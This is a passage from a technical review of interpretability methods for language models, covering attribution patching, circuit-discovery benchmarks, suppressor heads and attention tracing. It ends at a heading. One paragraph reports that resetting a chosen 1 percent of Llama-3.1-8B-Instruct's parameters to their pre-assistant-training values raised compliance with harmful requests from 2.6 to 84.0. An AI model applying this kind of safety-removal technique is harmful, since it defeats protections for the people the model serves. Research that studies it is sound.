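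This is strong evidence against correcting an estimate with the local second derivative alone. It is weaker evidence against AtP*, which Zhang and Wang describe as a local fix, because AtP* recalculates the softmax exactly without using its second derivative, and its GradDrop step blocks whole later layers. Zhang and Wang also leave AtP* out of their main comparison because it works on different units, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate.

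Zhang and Wang tested GIM, and its estimates for single heads were worse than those from ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. This doesn't contradict Edin and colleagues' results, because the two studies measured success differently. Zhang and Wang compared each estimate with the effect of patching one head. GIM is partly designed to estimate the effect of changing several parts together, so its estimates should differ from the single-head effect wherever masking occurs.

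The second-order correction has the opposite limitation, since it misses joint effects. In the example with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), patching one score has no effect, so even a perfect correction would give that score zero. Joint effects depend on the interaction between each pair of components, which is a different part of the curvature. Zhang and Wang leave these interactions out because the number of calculations would grow with the square of the number of components.

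### Learning the errors from a few measurements

Another way to reduce estimation error is to measure some of the errors directly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that on a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign. Its method, Guided-AP, patches a representative sample of components, finds the median error and adds it to the estimates for all the components it hasn't patched. It uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

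In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements for each layer of 14,336 neurons, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers used the components with the largest estimates to calculate the shift, the average error rose in eight of nine tests and nearly doubled in two of the three Gemma tests.

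Errors can also recur across prompts. For factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects by 75 to 79 percent. But on the naming task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52 percent, probably because the measured prompts weren't representative.

Guided-AP doesn't address masking, because it learns from the effects of patching one component at a time. The Guided-AP paper also notes that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that a circuit built from those components will reproduce the model's behaviour.

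The size of the errors depends on the model too. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found no significant correlation (r = 0.09). Attribution patching predicted that one type of input change would have the largest positive effect of all those tested, but the real effect was negative. An error like this could make a suppressor look like a component that promotes the answer.

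### Gradients along a path

Path-based methods use the gradient at more than one point. Integrated gradients, the standard one, averages the gradient at several points on a straight line between the original value and the replacement. EAP-IG applies this to edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores connections between components instead of the components themselves.

In the earlier example of a nearly flat softmax, the position's lead falls from 6 to −6, and its attention weight actually falls by 0.995.

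| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | −0.03 |
| Gradient at the start, with one second-order correction | −0.21 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | −3.00 |
| Average of five gradients along the line | −0.98 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | −0.99 |
| Softmax calculated exactly | −0.995 |

The midpoint estimate is impossible because an attention weight can't fall by more than 1. Midpoint gradients can still work well when the change is less abrupt. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that their estimates closely matched the effect of replacing a model's whole internal state at the position where it gives its answer. According to its analysis, when the set of prompts is suitably mirrored, gradients from the starting point have about twice the error of midpoint gradients, in the opposite direction.

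Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that many points on a straight line add little to the average gradient. For one connection in the naming task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line. Their method chooses a path that depends on the model, moving the activation at each step in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the replacement. On GPT-2 models of several sizes, this improved the faithfulness of the resulting circuits by up to 17.7 percent.

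However, the flat stretches belong in the average when one component moves along a straight line. The average gradient along that line, multiplied by the total change, approaches the real patching effect as the number of points increases. EAP-GP also multiplies the total change by an average gradient, but it takes the gradients from a different path, so its result isn't guaranteed to approach the real effect. Its better circuits show that it can choose connections well, but they don't show that it estimates each connection's effect more accurately.

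Both path-based methods were designed to fix estimation error. EAP-IG moves everything along the line at once, so it takes its gradients while other components are changing. Its scores may therefore include some joint effects, but it doesn't search for components that compensate for one another.

### Relevance propagation

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes credit back through a network using a set rule for each kind of layer. RelP holds the normalisation scale and attention weights constant and treats each activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. It needs no more runs of the network than attribution patching.

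On 100 pairs of naming prompts, RelP agreed with activation patching much better than ordinary gradients did for some components. For MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for gradients. Gains for attention outputs were smaller. RelP therefore estimated the pattern of effects more accurately, but correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size.

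RelP's rules make suppression harder to study. They hold attention weights constant, so no credit can pass back through queries and keys. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work mainly by changing the name movers' queries, and RelP can't credit them for that effect. Edin and colleagues criticise an earlier method for the same omission. One of RelP's optional rules for linear layers also emphasises positive contributions over negative ones, so it is poorly suited to finding suppressors.

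Holding attention and normalisation constant also leaves out two ways the model can compensate for a change. But Rezaei Jafari and colleagues judged RelP against the effects of patching single components, so their results don't show whether it corrects masking.

### Redundant components in a sorting model

Masking can involve whole groups of components. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten small transformers to sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Each model had four layers with four attention heads per layer. Ye ranked the components by gradient size and by how much accuracy fell under mean ablation. "Gradient bloats" were components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation.

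Ablating these components one at a time reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average loss from one component. A fair prediction would add up the losses from all of them. The ten models had 35 such heads in total, or about 3.5 each. If the joint test covered all of these heads and nothing else, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss was about four times that.

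The accuracy lost when the components were ablated together also varied widely between models, from 10 to 73 points, and two models lost all of their original accuracy. In another, ablating the components separately lowered accuracy by 9 points on average and ablating them together lowered it by 14, so there was little sign of compensation.

Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components. For most of the models, the joint test suggests instead that single ablations undervalue them. The components are important as a group even though each one is replaceable, so their high gradient rank may be more accurate. The study also doesn't test attribution patching directly, because its gradients measure how sensitive the loss is to a component's weights, not to its output.

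Ablating groups can reveal this kind of masking, but only if researchers know which components to group. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, which form about 680 million pairs, and compensation can involve more than two components. Testing every combination is impossible, so researchers need other evidence of which components do the same job.

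## From 2024: Scoring circuits that contain opposing components

Most methods for finding circuits score a model's parts one at a time and keep the best. The parts are usually edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. How a method treats the sign of a score largely determines whether the finished circuit contains any suppressors.

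### Two ways to search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the whole model and works back from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming edges in turn:

1. It replaces what arrives along one edge with the value from an altered prompt.
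2. It measures how much worse the circuit now does on the chosen metric.
3. If the loss is below a threshold, it removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it keeps the edge.

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaces these runs with attribution patching's gradient estimate of each edge's effect. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), ranks the edges by the absolute size of these estimates and keeps the top k. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the real patching effects. Even so, EAP was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

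ACDC discards suppressors if its metric is the logit difference, because removing a component that opposes the answer raises the difference rather than lowering it. Conmy and colleagues never recovered the negative heads on the naming task with this metric. Ranking edges by signed score has a similar effect, because suppressors rank last and enter the circuit only when it includes nearly the whole model.

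### Faithfulness with opposing parts

Suppose six promoters each add 1 to the logit difference and two suppressors each subtract 1.5. The promoters add 6, the suppressors subtract 3, and the model's logit difference is 3. A common formula for faithfulness is

faithfulness(C) = [M(C) − M(nothing)] / [M(whole model) − M(nothing)]

M(nothing) is the logit difference when every component takes its value from the altered prompt. Suppose it is 0 and all effects are additive. A circuit of three promoters then scores 3/3, or 100 percent, although it leaves out the other three promoters and all the suppressors. A circuit of all six promoters scores 200 percent, so it looks less faithful even though it includes more of the mechanism. A circuit can therefore score 100 percent even when components are missing. The simplified naming circuit without negative or backup heads matched GPT-2 small closely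 for the same reason.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares search methods on tasks such as naming, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The *MIB* website notes that people use "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the part of the model that makes it do a task well. The other is to find the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its failures. The benchmark has a score for each:

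CPR (circuit performance ratio) = area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows

CMD (circuit-model distance) = area between that curve and 1

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. Circuits that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

The table shows both scores for the example, with the area calculated as a simple average over the eight possible sizes. The mixed order adds four promoters, then a suppressor, a promoter, a suppressor and the last promoter.

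| Components kept | Ranked by signed score | Ranked by absolute score | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | −50% | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | −100% | 67% |
| 3 | 100% | −67% | 100% |
| 4 | 133% | −33% | 133% |
| 5 | 167% | 0% | 83% |
| 6 | 200% | 33% | 117% |
| 7 | 150% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CPR | 1.19 | −0.06 | 0.88 |
| CMD | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.25 |

The signed ranking scores better than the mixed order on CPR but worse on CMD. The two metrics differ most on the circuit containing only the six promoters, which has the best possible CPR but the worst CMD of any point on the signed curve.

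A good CMD doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains the suppressors either. If each size is only an upper limit, a method could submit the same three promoters at every size from three upwards. In the example, its CMD would be 0.125, half that of the mixed order.

### Ranking by absolute value

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) ranked edges by absolute score to find complete circuits, which include important components that work against the answer. The paper acknowledges that a signed ranking would produce better-performing circuits. The benchmark's standard code uses both rankings, signed for CPR and absolute for CMD, so a method's two scores for one task can come from two different circuits.

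In the example, absolute ranking adds the two suppressors first because they have the largest individual effects, so the circuits with up to four components score the wrong answer above the right one. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) found that absolute ranking can select too many negative edges in real models as well. They reserve a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and fill the rest by absolute score. With a share of three quarters, the four-component circuit in the example would have three promoters and one suppressor, and its faithfulness would be 50 percent instead of −33 percent.

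In tests on six combinations of model and task, this change alone improved CMD in three and worsened it in the other three. The best share also varied between tasks, so researchers have to tune it for each task.

Some edges are hard to rank by signed score because the sign changes with the sample of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues scored edges on ten samples of prompts from the same task. On the naming task in GPT-2 small, 9.1 percent of the edges had positive scores in some samples and negative scores in others. Filtering out unstable edges improved CPR in all six combinations but worsened CMD in four. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on the naming task, CPR improved from 2.26 to 2.62, while CMD worsened from 0.025 to 0.285.

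Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual edge-by-edge selection with an exact optimiser. It found circuits with much higher total scores, but these were hardly more faithful. They take this as a sign that the edge scores measure importance poorly. Adding up scores for single edges also ignores interactions such as self-repair, which no selection rule can recover.

### Measuring the whole distribution

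Another remedy is to use KL divergence as the metric, which penalises any departure from the model's predictions, including too much confidence in the right answer. Conmy and colleagues recovered the known naming circuit better with KL divergence (0.87) than with the logit difference (0.59), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

They still found the negative heads only at very low thresholds. This may be partly because KL divergence penalises the two kinds of error unequally. If the two candidates in the example are the only tokens, a logit difference of 3 gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. Removing promoters that add 1.5 to the difference lowers the probability to 0.82, with a KL divergence of 0.082. Removing one suppressor that subtracts 1.5 raises it to 0.99, with a divergence of only 0.034. A threshold between these two divergences would keep the promoters and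 discard the suppressor.

KL divergence also has a gradient of zero at the intact model, because the divergence there is zero, its minimum. EAP therefore gives every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using other metrics. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, solves it by taking gradients on blends of the original and altered prompts, where the predictions differ from those on the original prompt. They used five blends, which in theory makes EAP-IG take five times as long as EAP.

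Even then, a circuit that performs well can be missing components that oppose the answer. On a task where GPT-2 small names the category of a word, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a circuit of 2,000 edges that performed as well as the full model, while circuits based on real patching effects did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that the successful circuit may have left out important heads of this kind.

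ACDC can also target the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. Whenever the circuit's logit difference is above the model's, the search discards promoters it would otherwise keep, so the result depends on which edges it tests first. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the hand-found circuit.

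### Reporting the two sides separately

All these remedies combine promotion and suppression in one number. A researcher could instead report separately how much of each a circuit retains. In the example, a circuit of three promoters would retain 50 percent of the promotion and none of the suppression. A circuit of six promoters would retain all of the promotion but still none of the suppression, and only the whole model would retain all of both.

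Keeping separate totals requires deciding which components belong on which side. The brake heads in Qwen3-4B switch sides from prompt to prompt, so averaging their scores first could cancel them out. The totals would have to come from individual prompts, or from groups of prompts on which each component keeps the same sign. Because of self-repair, the totals also depend on which other components are in the circuit.

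### Current benchmark results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. No entry was best on both CMD and CPR. Nikankin and colleagues' entry did especially well on CMD, while the highest CPR scores came from a method that averages the edge scores of four other methods. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, however, Nikankin and colleagues' entry had a much worse CMD than EAP-IG (0.45 against 0.14), though a higher CPR (1.22 against 1.05).

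High CPR values were common even before the competition. On the naming task in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. The two scores use different rankings, so EAP-IG produced one set of circuits that stayed close to the model and another that exaggerated the model's preference about threefold.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, raised CPR much further. Their method learns one score for each component, and each training step works as follows:

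1. Pick a random circuit size k.
2. Give each component a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with its score, adjusting all the weights together until they add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's output mixed according to its weight. A weight of 1 keeps the component's own output, and a weight of 0 replaces it with its value from the altered prompt.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference.

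After training, the scores rank the components, and each larger circuit contains all the smaller ones. The method came first on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. In Arora and colleagues' own tests, it also beat the earlier methods they tuned for comparison, including GIM.

### A better explanation or fewer opponents

An average of 5.6 is far above 1, the value for a circuit that matches the model. Training rewards any increase in the logit difference, so in the additive example it would lead to the signed ranking, with all the promoters first and the suppressors last. Real circuits may also exceed 100 percent for other reasons, since keeping some components and replacing others can create combinations that never occur in the intact model. But every curve has to return to 100 percent when the circuit becomes the whole model, so the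 components added after the peak must together reduce the logit difference by a large amount.

Components left out of the circuit still run, but with values from a prompt that has a different answer. A head that lowers whatever the model is about to predict would then lower that other answer. Suppose that on the altered prompt the promoters contribute −6 and the suppressors +3, the reverse of their usual effects. M(nothing) is then −3. The suppressors oppose the correct answer in the intact model, but they help it when the circuit contains only the six promoters. That circuit's logit difference is 6 + 3 = 9, three times the model's, and its faithfulness is (9 + 3) / (3 + 3), which is again 200 percent.

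Arora and colleagues themselves identify two flaws in CPR. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others. Large circuits also contribute most of the area under the faithfulness curve. Even a random ordering scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

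They therefore add a score called compactness, which measures how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the rival, with more weight on small circuits. Matryoshka attribution was better than or close to integrated gradients on this score, depending on which kind of component they ranked. This is good evidence that it finds small sets of components that can produce the answer. But compactness can't detect missing suppressors either, since in the example the right answer has the higher logit with three promoters, six promoters or the whole model.

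Other results support using the method to find parts with strong effects. Rankings learned on one arithmetic task worked on related ones, and the same two attention heads were near the top of several rankings. In a separate experiment, Arora and colleagues used a version of the method to choose 1 percent of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reset them to their values from before the model's assistant training. The model's score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on maths problems hardly changed.

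The high CPR is therefore evidence about which components can produce an answer, but not about how strongly the intact model counteracts them. The low end of the ranking may be more useful for studying suppression, because components that reduce the logit difference should rank there. These would only be possible suppressors, since much of the opposition between components may serve to maintain the residual stream. Patching them in the intact model would then test whether they lower the answer's logit, lower a rival's or only cancel the output of other components.

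### AND, OR and ADDER gates

So far the example has assumed that effects add up. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways several components can feed into another. In an AND gate, the receiving component has its effect only if all the inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes part of the effect.

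A search that removes parts starts from the original run and replaces one input at a time. A search that adds parts starts from a run on the altered prompt and restores one input at a time. They find different gates:

| Gate with two inputs | Remove one from the original run | Restore one in the altered run | Which search finds the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Effect disappears | No change | Removing |
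| OR | No change | Full effect returns | Adding |
| ADDER | Part of the effect disappears | Part of the effect returns | Both |

EAP misses both inputs of an OR gate, since neither matters while the other is present. ACDC usually finds one. It can remove the first input it tests without any loss, but the second is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. Which input it keeps therefore depends on the order of the tests.

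In Chen and colleagues' analysis, a circuit can be faithful and still incomplete because the two criteria require different gate inputs. The smallest fully faithful circuit includes all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. They call a circuit complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. The smallest complete circuit includes all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate.

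To fix this, they run both searches and compare the results. Edges that only the removing search finds belong to AND gates, edges that only the adding search finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. They checked the labels on the naming task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

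Circuits from the combined search were about as faithful as those from removal alone, but they varied less between runs, and the model was damaged more when they were taken out. The OR gates mostly connected heads with the same function, as backup heads would, while AND gates tended to connect heads with different functions. The comparison works only if both searches keep about the same number of edges, because otherwise some ADDER edges get the wrong label.

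The three gates leave out inhibition. Suppose one component promotes a rival answer and another blocks it, so that the rival gets support only if the promoter is active and the blocker is inactive. Both are active in the original run, so the rival gets no support. Removing the blocker gives the rival support, but removing the promoter changes nothing. If both are inactive in the altered run, restoring the promoter gives the rival support, but restoring the blocker changes nothing.

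The removing search therefore finds only the blocker, and the adding search finds only the promoter. The combined method would label the blocker as part of an AND gate and the promoter as part of an OR gate, although they belong to the same mechanism. This matters because claims about elimination need evidence of both parts. Removing the blocker and then also the promoter would reveal the connection, because the rival would rise after the first removal and fall after the second.

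## From 2025: Tracing inhibition through features and attention patterns

We can more easily connect a blocker with the promoter it blocks if we know what each one responds to. Attention heads and MLP layers do many unrelated jobs, so in 2025 researchers at Anthropic began tracing answers through smaller units that often have a recognisable meaning. Their method can show one unit inhibiting another, but it leaves out units that inhibition has silenced completely and inhibition that works by moving attention.

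### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this network had up to 30 million units, called features, but only about a hundred were active at each token. People can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Its edges are the direct influences between nodes:

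edge(s → t) = activation(s) × weight(s → t)

The weight adds up all direct routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. To make the influences add up exactly, the method fixes the attention weights and the normalisation scale at their values from that run. A feature's total input is then the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature activates if this total exceeds a threshold.

### Features that leave no node

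Suppose a feature has a threshold of 0 and receives 5 units of excitation.

| Excitation | Inhibition | Total input | Activation | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | The feature and its excitation |
| 5 | −2 | 3 | 3 | The feature, its excitation and its inhibition |
| 5 | −6 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

The graph shows inhibition that weakens the feature, but not inhibition that reduces its activation to 0. An inactive feature also has no outgoing edges, because the value of each one is a product that includes the feature's activation.

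Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes, sometimes wrongly, that only active features matter. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. But the main attraction of the graphs is that they can reveal a mechanism nobody suspected, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

Inhibition that appears in the graph can still get lost in the analysis. The calculation of each node's influence on the output either takes the absolute value of every edge or sets the negative edges to 0, then scales each node's inputs to add up to 1. In the second row of the table, taking absolute values gives the inhibitor 2/7 of the influence but doesn't record that its effect was negative, while setting negative edges to 0 gives it no influence.

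Studying the second network's weights directly, without a prompt, has a similar problem. Many of these weights are interference between unrelated features. Filtering them out by keeping only the weights between features that tend to be active together would also discard the most effective inhibition, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time as its target.

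### The default "can't answer" response

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this apology. Other features, which respond to almost any conversation with a user, activate this group, so the model declines to answer by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

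A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would not show any "can't answer" features that had become inactive. The researchers found them by comparing the two prompts and examining features that were active on at least one. They expect to need pairs of prompts often. They also suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, but this search could miss features with more than one inhibitor. If a feature receives 5 units of excitation and two inhibitors each subtract 6, it stays inactive when either inhibitor is removed, because its total input is still −1.

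The same team also strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they weakened these features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". The inhibition can also go wrong. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that Karpathy didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active on this prompt, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

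These results support the circuit but don't fully explain the behaviour. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations.

The circuit resembles elimination because some features promote a default response and others inhibit it. But unlike in elimination, a "can't answer" feature may never become active, because the excitation and inhibition can cancel first. The inhibition also removes the option of declining to answer rather than a rival sport, so it doesn't explain why the model chose basketball. The circuit also differs from the encoded absences in image classifiers because its inhibiting features are active on the prompt researchers want to explain.

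### Inhibition that leaves no edge

Because an attribution graph fixes the attention weights, it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. For the naming task, such a graph could show Mary's name reaching the output through the name movers. It couldn't show the S-inhibition heads turning the name movers' attention away from John. (Edge attribution patching doesn't fix attention, but *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) found that it scores the S-inhibition heads too low to recover them all in small circuits.)

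Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". One was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but did not show why the model had attended to that letter rather than A or C.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. An attention score, the number that enters the softmax, compares a query from the attending position with a key from the position it may attend to. If the residual stream at both positions is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

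score = sum over query features i and key features j of a(i) × a(j) × [v(i) · W(QK) · v(j)] + bias and error terms

Here a is a feature's activation, v is its vector, and W(QK) is the matrix the head uses to compare the two positions. Each term, called a QK attribution, raises the score for attending to that position if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. The researchers first calculate what share of each edge in the graph passes through a given head, then list the largest terms for the important heads.

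QK attributions explain the score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores at other positions. Suppose a head attends only to the three options, and each starts with a score of 2.

| What the feature pairs do | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Attention to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Raise B by 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Lower A and C by 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.91 |

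In the last row, the terms for B are the same as in the first, so listing them wouldn't explain why attention to B rose. A researcher would have to inspect A and C as well. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative terms at every position, but they still have to find the important ones by hand.

### Heads that look for the correct option

In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found that features marking an answer as correct are active on the tokens of option B. At the answer position, other features indicate that the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The two kinds of feature interact positively in a small group of attention heads, so these heads attend to B and carry its letter to that position.

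The researchers tested this by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. They weakened the "correct answer" features on B and strengthened them on A or C, and these changes altered the model's answer as expected if the mechanism is correct.

In this account, the model selects the correct option at this step without needing any component to suppress the wrong ones. The model might still have ruled out the wrong options earlier, when it worked out which answer to mark as correct. Kamath and colleagues couldn't trace that stage fully because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens. Their description also covers only what the heads do on this task, and a similar head that Luger and colleagues studied had a broader role.

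### Inhibiting attention to the right answer

A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found strong inhibition in heads of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent when the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer.

The "correct answer" features still favoured the right option in 93 percent of cases, so the model had usually identified it. But the answer-selection heads, which normally attend to that option, often attended to the wrong one. The researchers traced this to a negative interaction between a "refuse-and-redirect" feature at the position where the model answers and "harm detection" features on the options. The "refuse-and-redirect" feature usually activates when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. In one typical answer-selection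 head, its interaction with the "harm detection" features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. It had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features.

Weakening that one feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. Weakening it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. An attribution graph with fixed attention would have shown only that the model copied the wrong letter.

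The interaction can change the choice between two options only if it lowers their scores by different amounts. If it works as described, the harm features should therefore be more active on the correct option. Consistent with this, strengthening a harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 percent, but weakening it on the correct option didn't reliably help. Anthropic suggests that several harm features may be involved, and found interactions with error terms that it could not explain. It presents the work as preliminary.

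An accuracy of 48.1 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. This fits the researchers' finding that the opposing interactions give the options similar attention scores, with the wrong one often slightly higher. If the mechanism reliably reversed the answer, accuracy would have been close to zero.

### Heads that check whether two things agree

Kamath and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a yes-or-no question, whether a banana is yellow. The model answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". Two groups of attention heads directly check whether the colour matches the fruit: "concordance" heads support "Yes" and "discordance" heads support "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

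| Stated colour | Colour–banana pairs in concordance heads | Colour–banana pairs in discordance heads | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raise attention to "banana" | Lower attention to "banana" | Yes |
| Red | Lower attention to "banana" | Raise attention to "banana" | No |

When concordance heads attend to "banana", they write information that activates a feature for plausible properties. Discordance heads write information that activates a feature for statements that don't fit. The original kind of attribution graph couldn't explain the difference, because both features received strong input from similar features on "banana". Different heads carried that input to each feature.

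Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism on the "yellow" prompt by changing only the queries of these heads, weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head in either group could also flip an answer, but turning "No" into "Yes" required larger changes than the reverse. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one strong sign of disagreement is enough to reject it.

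The same heads distinguished a correct sum, 18 + 5 = 23, from an incorrect one, 18 + 6 = 23. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model calculated the sum first. A feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 was active on "23", and it interacted with the 5 or the 6 as the colours did with "banana".

The same pair of features activates one group of heads and inhibits the other, so each answer depends on both promotion and inhibition. The experiments don't show how much the inhibition matters. Changing the queries affected both groups at once, and scaling one head's output shows that a strong enough output can change the answer, not that the opposing heads had to be inhibited. Removing only the negative terms would test this.

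Self-repair complicates these experiments too. In a simpler task, the model had to complete "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text. To prevent that answer, Kamath and colleagues had to change the attention of roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads had been compensating, as in the Hydra effect.

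### Tracing attention from one run

Other methods trace attention in the original model without training a second network. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced ACC++, an improved version of a method called attention-causal communication. It needs one forward run of the model and no altered prompts:

1. Choose a head and a position that it attends to.
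2. Split the residual stream at the attending position into the outputs of earlier components, then split each output into the separate directions that the head's query-key matrix reads.
3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the attention weight.
4. Remove the pieces with the highest scores until the attention weight falls below a threshold.
5. Repeat the process for the heads that wrote those pieces.

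The method also applies steps 2 to 4 to the positions the head could attend to. Because ACC++ measures the attention weight after the softmax, it can credit a piece for lowering the scores of competing positions. In the three-option example, it would credit a signal that lowered A and C, even if the signal left B's score unchanged.

Franco and colleagues traced the naming task in GPT-2 small and found different signals depending on which name came first. In one prompt, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked Kelly as the "second item in a parallel pair", and S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final position. Name mover 9.9 then attended to Kelly.

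Franco and colleagues describe head 8.6 as suppressing Jack, but according to their label, its signal matches Kelly. A prompt with three names would show which account is right. Attention should be split between the other two names if the signal works against the first, but go only to the second if the signal favors it.

When the right name came first, name mover 9.9 received a signal pointing partly in the opposite direction. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that a single direction can control which name this head avoids. Franco and colleagues labeled the signals in this case more generally, for example as representing tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

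The detailed account of suppression comes from one representative prompt for each order of names in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied mainly with the wording of the sentence, and in Gemma-2 2B they didn't clearly vary with either name order or wording. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model wrote them from examples of text. In the paper's statistical test, 63 percent of the labels in GPT-2 small described their signals better than chance, compared with 31 percent in Gemma. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so it can miss earlier steps in a chain of inhibition.

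### Credit for the two mentions of a name

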